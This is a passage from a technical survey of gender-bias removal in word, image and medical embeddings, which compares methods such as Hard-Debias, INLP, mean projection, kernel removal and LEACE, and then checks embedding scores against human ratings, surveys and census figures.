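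Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They labelled each remaining word by its projection onto "he" minus "she" in an embedding without debiasing, and ran three main tests:

- Clustering: they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and sorted them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around centres without seeing any labels.
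- Neighbours: they counted the male-labelled words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated the result with the word's original projection.
- Classification: they trained a support-vector machine on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.

| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-Debiased | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
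| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classification accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". WEAT with first names still showed significant associations with career and family, maths and arts, and science and arts. The highest p-value was 0.047, for science and arts in the Hard-Debiased embedding.

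Neighbours survive because the edit barely changes most similarities. Projecting a unit vector g out of two words w and v changes their inner product from w · v to

w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

If two words each have a component of 0.3 along g, removing g lowers their inner product by 0.09. If each component is 0.08 in size, the average for occupations in the 2016 study, the inner product changes by only 0.0064.

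### What the labels and the classifier imply

The labels in these tests are words' original projection scores on "he" minus "she", not human judgements, so the tests measure how well the rest of a word's vector predicts that score.

Choosing the most extreme words makes this prediction easier. Suppose scores on the removed direction have a correlation of 0.5 with a score that remains after the removal, and both are normally distributed. The signs of the two scores then agree for 67% of words across the whole vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 26,189 words, the size of the Hard-Debiased one, they agree for about 84% of the 5,000 most extreme words and about 92% of the 1,000 most extreme. High accuracy on extreme words can therefore occur even when the association across the whole vocabulary is moderate.

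The classifier that recovered the attribute used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compares words by distance and can produce curved boundaries. Because the classifier was not linear, its 88.88% accuracy does not by itself show that any linear information remained.

K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is a hyperplane. The clusters matched the labels for 92.5% of the words after the direction was removed, so at least one linear classifier is that accurate on the same words. This doesn't contradict the equal-means theorem, because Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a direction computed from ten word pairs, not the difference between the centroids of the groups that Gonen and Goldberg later labelled.

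*MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) similarly attributes the 2019 results partly to a mismatch between the direction along which gendered words are spread and the direction that debiasing removes, and partly to the use of a nonlinear classifier. Its two-step method did better than earlier ones on the 2019 tests, but its advantage was much smaller on the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) makes the two gender clusters less distinct by projecting out one of the embedding's dominant directions before applying the 2016 method.

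### Removing the centroid difference from the same words

Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested the centroid difference, the direction given by the theorem. They used GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words and labelled the 7,500 closest to "he" minus "she" as male and the 7,500 closest to "she" minus "he" as female. They then compared one projection along this direction with 35 rounds of INLP, following the experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues.

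| Test | Original | One mean projection | 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 50.6% | about 50.5% |
| Small neural network, accuracy | not reported | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| Match between clusters and gender (V-measure) | not reported | 0.53% | 0.67% |
| Neighbour score | 85.2% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, maths and arts | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
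| WEAT, science and arts | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

The V-measure is 100% when clusters match the labels perfectly and 0% when they are unrelated. Clusters that were obvious in the Hard-Debiased embedding disappear after a single projection along the centroid difference. This is expected because two-cluster k-means can only find groups on either side of a hyperplane. The neighbour score falls much less, and a small neural network still recovers most of the labels, so the projection removes the linear signal but not the nonlinear one.

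Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether INLP scored lower on two of the WEAT tests because its extra rounds remove more gender information. They followed the mean projection with 34 projections along random directions and repeated this 500 times. On average, WEAT scores fell to about the same level as with INLP for career and family, to a slightly higher level for maths and arts, and close to zero for science and arts. Random projections alone did not lower the scores in most cases.

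The same control shows that most of INLP's gain on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, comes from reducing the number of dimensions. The embedding's correlation with the ratings was 0.373 originally, 0.385 after the mean projection and 0.489 after INLP. The mean projection followed by random ones gave 0.478 on average, and random projections alone gave 0.447. INLP's extra rounds also disturb the embedding more than the mean projection does. Of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, INLP changed 43 and the mean projection changed 8.

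Other studies also found that nonlinear information survives linear removal, although the amount depends on the classifier. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports 75% accuracy for an RBF support-vector machine after INLP, against a baseline of 50%. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), removing 30 directions chosen for their covariance with the label still left nonlinear classifiers able to predict gender from GloVe. Removing the first of these directions did not change a linear classifier's accuracy. By the equal-means theorem, this direction cannot have been the exact difference between the class centroids of the classifier's training words.

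### When an edit makes gender easier to read

Most debiasing methods for word vectors change only the neutral words, which can unexpectedly make classifiers of whole texts less fair. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) used GloVe vectors to classify biographies by occupation and found that the classifier was less fair with debiased vectors than with the original ones.

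According to the paper, debiasing makes the average gender component of all the words in a biography a clearer signal of the person's gender. With ordinary vectors, this signal is weak because neutral words add noise to the average. Debiasing removes that noise by setting the neutral words' gender components to zero, while leaving words such as "she" unchanged.

For example, suppose a biography has 50 words. Two are gendered, and their components along the gender direction are +0.5 for a woman and −0.5 for a man. The other 48 are neutral, with random components that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The gendered words shift the average component by 0.02, while the neutral words add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.028. The sign of the average then identifies the person's gender 76% of the time. Setting the neutral words' components to zero raises this to 100%.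 Strong debiasing, which also edits the gendered words, removed this signal in the 2019 experiments.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues avoided the problem by editing vectors for whole biographies. They used mean projections to remove one centroid difference for each of 28 occupations, then measured the gap between women and men in how often a classifier named the right occupation. With FastText word vectors, the typical gap fell from 0.172 to 0.092 with the mean projections and 0.103 with 150 rounds of INLP. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 77.9% to 75.6% with the mean projections and 73.6% with INLP. With BERT vectors, 300 rounds of INLP left a smaller gap than the mean projections, 0.065 against about 0.085.

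### Does curved removal work better than linear removal?

If gender follows a curved surface in the embedding, a method that can remove curved structure should beat a projection. Vargas and Cotterell, in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this with kernels. A kernel gives the inner product that two words would have in a larger "feature space", where a flat subspace can correspond to a curved surface among the original vectors. They ran pair-PCA in the feature space and removed the leading components from all words, which changes the similarity of words z and w to

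κ(z, w) − the sum over removed components k of β_k(z)β_k(w)

Here κ is the kernel and β_k(w) is the word's projection onto component k. With an ordinary inner product and one component, this is the formula for the linear edit above.

They then repeated two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests:

| Removal | RBF classifier, word2vec | RBF classifier, GloVe | Profession neighbours, word2vec | Profession neighbours, GloVe |
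|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.8% | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| Linear | 70.2% | 75.7% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| RBF kernel | 71.6% | 75.4% | 0.678 | 0.681 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 71.5% | 75.3% | 0.675 | 0.680 |
| Laplace kernel | 72.0% | 91.4% | 0.708 | 0.715 |

The WEAT results were similar. In word2vec, the effect size for career and family was 1.622 before removal, 1.327 after linear removal and between 1.311 and 1.321 after removal with the three kernels.

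Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable model of gender bias, but their results show only that these kernels remove no more than a projection does. After every version of the removal, the RBF classifier still recovers gender with accuracy well above the 50% expected by chance, so no version captures everything the classifier uses. Both kinds of removal also learn from the same matched pairs and may miss gender associations that the pairs do not contain. Vargas and Cotterell caution that a better nonlinear method may exist.

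Vargas and Cotterell's linear result of 70.2% is much lower than Gonen and Goldberg's 88.88%, although both papers started from Google News vectors and tested an RBF classifier on 4,000 words. Vargas and Cotterell edited every word instead of only the neutral ones, and their classifier settings may have differed too. Recovery rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

Later work achieved stronger nonlinear removal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which learns a projection that matches the groups' distributions, not only their means. In tests that included gender in GloVe, probe accuracy fell to near-random levels in some configurations. The attribute became harder to recover as LEOPARD kept fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure leaves less room for other information.

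### Removing principal components one at a time

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, computed the principal components of gender-pair differences, such as "he" minus "she", in GloVe, word2vec and FastText. They then removed the components one at a time and cumulatively to examine how much each contributes. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%.

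A share of 48% shows that the pairs have a good deal in common, but it also leaves more than half of the variation outside the first component. If n pair differences have equal lengths and an average cosine of r, and nobody subtracts their mean, the first component accounts for about

r + (1 − r)/n

For ten pairs with an average cosine of 0.5, the value Zhang and colleagues found, the result is 55%. The cumulative shares are harder to interpret because n differences span at most n dimensions. With ten pairs, ten components would explain everything, however little the pairs had in common.

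Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings, and removing later components made almost no further difference. This result follows largely from the definition of direct bias, which is the average size of the projection onto a gender direction g. If g is the first component, removing it makes every projection exactly zero. If g is only close to the first component, a small part of g remains. The later components are perpendicular to the first, so removing them can reduce direct bias only slightly more. The drop therefore confirms that the projection worked, but it provides little information about how the embedding encodes gender.

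WEAT scores fell more slowly, and sometimes rose, as Kresin and colleagues removed more components. They inferred that the associations WEAT measures are spread across many dimensions. A simpler explanation is that WEAT depends on a different direction.

As shown earlier, WEAT compares words with a single vector computed from its attribute lists, here called h. Let Δ be the average normalised vector of one target set minus that of the other, for example career words minus family words. The unstandardised WEAT score is Δ · h. Leaving aside the rescaling of vectors to length 1, removing a unit vector u changes it to

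Δ · h − (Δ · u)(h · u)

Suppose the removed direction is u = (1, 0) and the WEAT score is h·Δ, where h = (0.8, 0.6) is 37 degrees from u. If Δ = (0.3, 0.4), removing u lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.24. If Δ = (−0.3, 0.8), it raises the score from 0.24 to 0.48, because the removed component had been cancelling part of the association. The score can therefore fall slowly or rise even though WEAT depends on only one direction, h. Removing h itself would bring the score to zero.

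Haghighatkhah and colleagues cut three WEAT scores by 66–76% with a single mean projection computed from a much larger set of words. This result is also evidence against the idea that the associations must be spread across many dimensions.

Kresin and colleagues also found that removing more components moved words further from their original positions and changed more of their neighbours. The movement is unavoidable, since removing another perpendicular component either increases the distance or leaves it unchanged. The change in neighbours is more informative because it shows that the extra components contained meaning that other words share.

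### Coordinates and directions in image embeddings

Tests on images also raise the question of which alternatives a method should be compared with. Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in a shared embedding space, so a photograph is close to its description. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of removing gender, race and age from such embeddings.

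The earlier method SFID finds the coordinates that best predict the attribute and replaces their values with averages from images whose attribute is hard to classify. Zhao and colleagues' method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), instead projects out directions found by INLP. It then adds the same neutral vector to every image's embedding, which restores typical values along the removed directions without reintroducing a difference between the groups.

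They trained linear probes on CLIP embeddings of faces after each edit. SFID replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates.

| Attribute | Equal-chance accuracy | Original | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Race, seven groups | 14.3% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Age, nine groups | 11.1% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

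The results are good evidence against editing coordinates. Replacing a fifth of them hardly affects a linear probe, which can use the information in the rest. Removing ten directions, however, also damages information about other attributes. Doing this for race lowered the gender probe's accuracy from 94.7% to 68.3%.

Zhao and colleagues also infer that the attribute is spread across several directions, because removing one has little effect. This does not follow, because SPD's first direction comes from a classifier, and removing a classifier direction can leave much of the centroid difference in place, as the correlated example for INLP showed. For gender, the relevant comparison would be with removing the centroid difference or with LEACE, and the study includes neither. For race and age, one direction would not be expected to suffice, since the seven race groups can require six directions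 and the nine age groups can require eight.

The main result is that removing five directions improves fairness by an average of 18.5% over the best existing method. The comparison methods, none of which removes only one direction, are SFID; CLIP-clip, which deletes 60 coordinates; DeAR, which trains a correction to the embedding; and Prompt-Debias, which learns changes to the text prompt.

SPD's lead is also smaller than 18.5% in the detailed results. Compared with SFID, usually the strongest competitor, SPD reduced the gap between women and men in predicted occupations by 1–2% and the gender skew of image search results by 6–17%. In image generation, it reduced a combined measure of mismatches with the requested gender by 2–4%, and the skew for neutral prompts by a similar amount. The differences average less than 5%, and many are small compared with the reported uncertainty.

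Only one of the application tests, image search with a CLIP model, includes one-direction SPD. The skew was 0.188 without debiasing, 0.161 with one direction removed, 0.118 with five removed, and 0.141 with SFID. The standard deviations were between about 0.08 and 0.10, so even this comparison is uncertain.

### Faces after LEACE

He et al. tested a single direction on image embeddings. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings", and embeddings from four general-purpose models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). They formed 85 pairs of labels, each with one attribute as the task and another as the information to hide.

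The experiment used three sets of people: one to fit LEACE, one to train attackers to recover the hidden attribute, and one to test those attackers. All photographs of a person stayed in the same set, so attackers could not succeed by recognising individuals.

They measured success by AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, whether the attribute is common or rare.

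After LEACE, the average results over the 85 pairs were as follows:

| Attacker | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The theorem guarantees the first value, and sampling error is enough to explain the second. LEACE was fitted on roughly 93,000 images with 768 coordinates each. For an attribute that 20% of the images have, the formula for the leftover mean difference allows an AUROC of up to about 0.56.

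The neural network can still recover most of the attribute information after LEACE removes every linear trace of it. When the network is also given the task label, it reaches an AUROC of 0.860–0.900 among images with the same label. It keeps 91.5–97.3% of its original advantage over guessing, which implies an AUROC of about 0.89–0.92 before LEACE.

Removing one direction is thus almost enough to stop a linear probe, even with CLIP, but not nearly enough to hide the attribute. *MANCE* (2026), a nonlinear eraser evaluated on CLIP embeddings of the same dataset, uses LEACE only as the first stage of its full version. The next stages match the groups' covariances along two directions, then make nonlinear changes.

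### Chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis

CelebA attributes are mostly harmless stand-ins for sensitive ones, so He et al. used the chest X-rays introduced earlier for a more realistic case. In their scenario, a hospital shares embeddings so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, because a chest tube reveals past treatment.

Tubes and collapsed lungs are strongly associated, with 88% of images with a tube also showing a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore guess tube status quite well. If we rank a random image with a tube and a random image without one by diagnosis, the image with the tube ranks higher with probability 0.88 × 0.89 = 0.78, and the two tie about 20% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.886 without using the embedding.

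Pairs of patients with the same diagnosis make up about a fifth of all the pairs in the ordinary AUROC, so the ordinary score can hide the results for those pairs. He and colleagues therefore also calculated a conditional AUROC, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis. The main results are for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is the task-conditional version of LEACE. The strongest attacker in each test was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, chosen on separate data.

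| AUROC for | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings would have passed two common checks. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and the attack on all patients reaches 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. But an attacker can still rank patients with the same diagnosis, scoring 0.771 (95% interval 0.744–0.797). Scores were lower for two other image models, 0.671 for DINOv2 and 0.648 for BiomedCLIP, although their neural-network attackers alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

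Logistic regression reaches 0.606, so part of this leakage is linear, though some of that could be sampling error. To rule out sampling error, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the embeddings being released, which were also the ones the attacker would be tested on, so that their overall means were equal. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE, fitted in the same way, reduced these values to 0.502 and 0.483. The leakage that remains after LEACE therefore comes from differences within each diagnosis, which the theorem predicts can persist when the overall means are equal.

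The nonlinear part is larger. Even in this favourable setting, a neural network reached 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

Orthogonalisation uses each patient's tube label to subtract the overall difference between patients with and without a tube from the embedding. This made the tube label easier to recover than with no removal. The neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, and by 0.066 and 0.142 for the other two models.

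The nurses and surgeons from the earlier example show how this can happen. The overall difference between women and men was (1.6, 1), most of it due to profession. Within each profession, women differed from men by only (0, 1). Subtracting the overall difference from the women changes the difference within each profession to (−1.6, 0), so women and men in the same profession end up further apart.

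### What task-conditional removal costs

TC-LEACE's main benefit is that it preserves the diagnosis. LEACE lowers a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lung by 0.176, whereas TC-LEACE lowers it by 0.042. Because tubes and collapsed lungs often occur together, the centroid difference for tubes contains much of the signal for the diagnosis. After LEACE, a linear probe detects treated collapsed lungs less well than untreated ones. A neural network's AUROC falls by only 0.021, so LEACE mostly makes the diagnosis harder for linear probes to detect without deleting it.

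This benefit does not come with better protection within a diagnosis, where the two methods score 0.771 and 0.767. TC-LEACE also has costs of its own:

- It leaves tube status easier to infer across all patients, with an AUROC of 0.857 instead of 0.804, because it deliberately keeps the information that the diagnosis provides.
- It needs both labels for every image used in fitting, and enough examples of each combination. Only about 100 of the fitting images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. In patients without a collapsed lung, logistic regression did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, at 0.651 against 0.608.
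- It can remove two directions where LEACE removes one, which is a slight disadvantage when the attribute and the task are almost unrelated.

The CelebA results depend on association in the same way. For the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear accuracy loss that came from comparing images with different values of the hidden attribute. For the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the average reduction in accuracy loss was small and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

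The medical evidence comes from one pair of labels in one hospital's images, and only 34 images in each test set show a tube but no collapsed lung. He et al. recommend task-conditional removal when the task and the attribute are strongly associated. They recommend nonlinear erasure or restricted access to the embeddings when attackers may use neural networks.

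## Comparing direction scores with human ratings and population statistics

Most of the word-vector tests described so far used labels from an embedding, so they cannot show whether a projection agrees with anything outside that embedding. To check this, researchers project many entities onto a direction and correlate the scores with human ratings, survey answers or census figures. The correlation r is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variation in one set that is explained by a straight-line fit to the other.

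This check matters because social scientists also use the scores where nobody has collected ratings. *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), for instance, applies a gender dimension based on five female and five male words to 3,495 social categories.

### Semantic projection

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested 17 features, including gender, size, danger and intelligence. For each feature, they chose three words for each end of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". They then averaged the nine vector differences between words at opposite ends, which equals the difference between the centroids of the two labelled sets.

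The researchers used GloVe vectors for nine categories: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. Most categories had 50 items. For each combination of category and feature, 25 crowd-workers rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers dropped four combinations on which raters barely agreed, leaving 52.

The median correlation between projections and average ratings was 0.47, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.21 to 0.65. Disagreement between raters explains little of the shortfall, because the ratings from two halves of the raters had a median correlation of 0.94. The results for a single feature often varied widely between categories:

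| Feature | Correlation with ratings in each category |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
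| Indoors or outdoors | sports 0.65, clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

The evidence that one direction works across different kinds of entity is strongest for gender. The intelligence direction ranks names and sports moderately well but is almost useless for ranking animals.

A low correlation does not prove that the embedding lacks the information. For animals, the correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for the size direction and only 0.07 for the weight direction, although bigger animals are generally heavier. The size direction would probably have predicted the weight ratings much better than the weight direction did.

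Both ends of the scale are necessary. When Grand and colleagues projected items onto the average of the words at only one end, the median correlation fell to 0.06. They also checked whether the good results depended on a few extreme items, such as whales and mice. Among the 32 combinations with significant results, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47. Removing them also made the ratings less reliable, and the researchers found no evidence that it affected the projections more than the ratings.

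With other models, the median correlation was 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for FastText, 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo, an early contextual model. All of these models date from 2018 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current large language models.

### Why a good ranking in each category is not enough

Each of these correlations covers only one category. Adding the same number to all the scores in a category, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. The results for gender therefore do not show that a name and a sport with the same score are equally feminine, or that a score of zero is neutral in both categories.

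They also do not show that gender is encoded the same way in each category. In the earlier example of actors and athletes, the difference between women and men was (1, 1) among actors and (1, −1) among athletes, and the pooled direction was (1, 0). Suppose that the two coordinates vary independently among the women and among the men in each profession, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Scores on the pooled direction then correlate with gender at 0.71 in both professions. A direction chosen for actors alone would reach 0.82, because it also uses the second coordinate.

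Even a very high correlation allows individual errors. For names and gender, the best result, the projections and the ratings ordered 87% of pairs the same way. The median across all 52 combinations was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Fitting the direction to ratings

If human ratings are available, researchers can also use them to choose the direction. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, did this with the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected. For words with vectors wᵢ and ratings yᵢ, they looked for a direction f that minimises

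the sum over all words of (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

where c and b convert ratings into projections. Ratings alone worked badly. With GloVe, the fitted direction ordered 54% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the usual direction from seed words. The reason is the one that makes perfect separation of 20 words uninformative: with 300 coordinates and about 50 words, many directions fit the ratings exactly. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, they still got a perfect fit every time.

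Their best method therefore combines ratings with seed words. It gives the seed words extreme ratings and adds them to the training data, and it penalises the fitted direction for having a low cosine with the seed direction. The score rose to 80% with GloVe and improved for all 50 combinations of category and feature they analysed.

The scoring rule exaggerates this gain. It compares each test word with both the other test words and the training words, whose ratings the method has already used. Suppose a method reproduces the ratings of 40 training words exactly but has no information about ten test words, and places them all near the middle in random order. On average, a test word's true position is a quarter of the ranking away from the middle, so it is in the right order relative to 75% of the training words. About nine tenths of the comparisons are between a test word and a training word,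 and the rest are right half the time, so the method scores about 72%. The seed direction does not use the training ratings, so an uninformative one would score 50%.

If the combined method fits its training words nearly exactly, its 80% with GloVe is a modest success, and its 71% with BERT and 69% with RoBERTa may show no success. Its prediction errors support this reading. The ratings were standardised, so always guessing the average would give a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method's error was 0.7 with GloVe but 2.0 with BERT and 1.9 with RoBERTa.

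Erk and Apidianaki also give two complete rankings of test words, which allow a comparison without any training words:

| Test words | Pairs in the right order, seed direction | Pairs in the right order, combined method |
|---|---|---|
| 13 animals by size | 63% | 82% |
| 21 items of clothing by wealth | 79% | 73% |

The combined method is much better for the animals and slightly worse for the clothes, though each result comes from a single split of the data. The rankings also contain errors that are not visible in an average. The seed direction ranks an ant as the third-largest of the 13 animals, ahead of a seal, and the combined method still ranks it ahead of a hamster.

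For gender, the ratings added almost nothing: the score rose from 81% to 82% for clothing, from 81% to 84% for sports and from 85% to 86% for professions, and stayed at 87% for names. Erk and Apidianaki also caution that human ratings are a suitable standard in cognitive science but less so in social science, where the raters may have biases of their own. A direction fitted to ratings of how feminine jobs are would reflect the raters' ideas about those jobs.

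### Which beliefs about people the scores match

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, treated beliefs as the thing to measure. They asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "nurse", "boss", "toddler" and "thug". The questions covered 17 dimensions:

- how good, powerful and active such people are
- their typical age and gender
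- the percentage who belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups
- how strongly the identity brings to mind each of seven institutions, such as family, medicine or politics

The researchers compared the answers with scores from twelve public embeddings, using various word lists and formulas. They also included three older surveys. The average correlation across all these combinations was 0.32.

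How well the scores matched the survey depended more on the attribute than on the method. Scores for associations with institutions matched best. Scores for gender also matched well, but those for race matched poorly, and scores for goodness and power were more accurate than those for activity. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by up to 0.35. The choice of words usually had little effect, but for gender, replacing "he" and "she" with the words from the ends of the survey's own scale lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

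Most of the differences in accuracy between attributes followed from how much the identities varied on each attribute in the survey. The correlation between this variance and an attribute's estimated effect on accuracy was 0.91. Some correlation would arise even if every direction were equally precise. Suppose each score equals the true belief plus random error with a variance of 1. The correlation between scores and true beliefs is then 0.89 if beliefs have a variance of 4, but 0.45 if they have a variance of 0.25.

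The comparison between gender and race therefore depends on which words the researchers choose. Of the 57 identities, 12 are gendered by definition, including "mother", "brother" and "lady", so the good result for gender partly reflects dictionary meanings. Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a list of strongly racialised but ungendered identities might reverse the order. The same caution applies to Grand and colleagues, who included 20 common male and 20 common female names and tried to balance the professions by stereotypical gender.

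Joseph and Morgan also examined individual beliefs. For each identity, they found the other identities that respondents had clearly placed above or below it, then counted how many were on the same side in the embedding. With the best embedding and formula for each attribute, an average of 74.9% were. The ranking was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs, which is partly to be expected because an extreme word is far from most others and a moderate error rarely changes its place. Some errors remain unexplained. On the dimension for Black people, the embedding ranked "thug" and "criminal" perfectly but not "liberal", which was similar to them in the other respects the researchers considered.

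In the Hard-Debiased embedding, Joseph and Morgan found that the correlation between gender scores and survey beliefs was 0.05 for occupations from the 2016 study but 0.4 for their own identities. The 2016 method deliberately leaves a gender component in words such as "mother" and "brother", so the 0.4 correlation does not show that stereotypes survived debiasing. A correlation for the ungendered identities alone would be more informative.

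### Agreement with facts and agreement with stereotypes

A survey can establish what people believe about nurses, while a census counts how many nurses are women. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, compared embeddings with both. They averaged the vectors of female words to get v₁ and those of male words to get v₂, then subtracted a word's distance to one from its distance to the other. This is close to a projection, because for squared distances

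‖w − v₁‖² − ‖w − v₂‖² = 2w · (v₂ − v₁) + ‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖²

The last two terms are the same for every word, so only the inner product with the centroid difference affects the ranking. Garg and colleagues used ordinary distances, but found that using cosines gave very similar results, with a correlation above 0.95 in most cases.

In the Google News embedding, the gender scores of occupations accounted for 49.9% of the variation in the gap between women's and men's shares of US workers in 2015, a correlation of about 0.71. Ethnicity scores, which used surnames as group words, accounted for 27.9% of the variation between occupations for Hispanic people relative to white people, and 6.5% for Asian people. The study could not include Black Americans because its method for choosing surnames produced nearly the same list for them as for white Americans. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*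 (2024) extends the comparison with labour statistics to groups defined by more than one attribute, such as race and gender, across 143 occupations.

Garg and colleagues also used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990. The gender scores correlated significantly with the census in every decade, but in the decade with the weakest correlation they accounted for only 12.3% of the variation. In each decade, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to the male words, so a neutral score did not correspond to an evenly mixed occupation.

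To separate facts from stereotypes, Garg and colleagues used occupations with both census shares and crowd-workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male each job is. The ratings accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the embedding scores, and the census shares for 45.2%. In their 2017 preprint, they regressed the embedding scores on both measures together. The ratings remained a strong predictor (p < 0.00001), but the census shares no longer had a significant effect (p > 0.2).

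In a related test in the published version, Garg and colleagues used census shares to predict both the embedding scores and the human judgements, then compared the errors of the two predictions. The errors had a correlation of 0.811, meaning that jobs with more female embedding scores than the census predicted also tended to be judged more female than predicted. The scores therefore follow beliefs about jobs more closely than the actual workforce. They are a poor substitute for employment statistics, and they can still reflect stereotypes even when they match the census.

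There is often no census data on personality traits, so Garg and colleagues compared embedding scores with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated how strongly 230 adjectives were associated with women or men. The relationship was significant but weak, and the scores explained as little as 9.5% of the variation in the ratings. They also used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose adjectives, such as "industrious" or "superstitious", to describe Chinese people. The scores explained 14.6% of the variation in the students' answers. Changes in the scores between 1933 and 1969 explained 47.2% of the variation in how the answers changed, but the reported p-value implies that this figure is based on only about a dozen adjectives. These correlations are evidence that the embeddings contain the students' prejudices, and they provide no information about Chinese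 people.

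## Audits of entity vectors in recommender systems and knowledge graphs

Crowd-workers can rate how feminine a profession seems but not a listener's vector, so audits of recommender systems and knowledge graphs use other standards, such as the recorded gender of users, the make-up of a podcast's audience, or the number of women and men in a database who hold an occupation. The Spotify study by Beattie and colleagues is a detailed example because it computes several directions from the same users and applies them all to the same podcasts.

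### A podcast recommender with and without gender

The study examines a production model that selects a pool of podcasts for each user, and other components then rank the pool. The model is a deep neural network that imitates matrix factorisation, a method that predicts engagement from the inner product of a user vector and an item vector. Its inputs are user features, podcast identifiers and records of whether users engaged with a podcast. The researchers trained one version with the user's gender as an input and one without.

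The study used a sample of 9,500 women and 9,500 men registered in the United States, and the vectors of 31,181 English-language podcasts. It tested two genres with no podcasts in common, true crime and sports. Earlier studies had found that true crime attracts mostly women and sports mostly men, and Spotify's listening data confirmed both.

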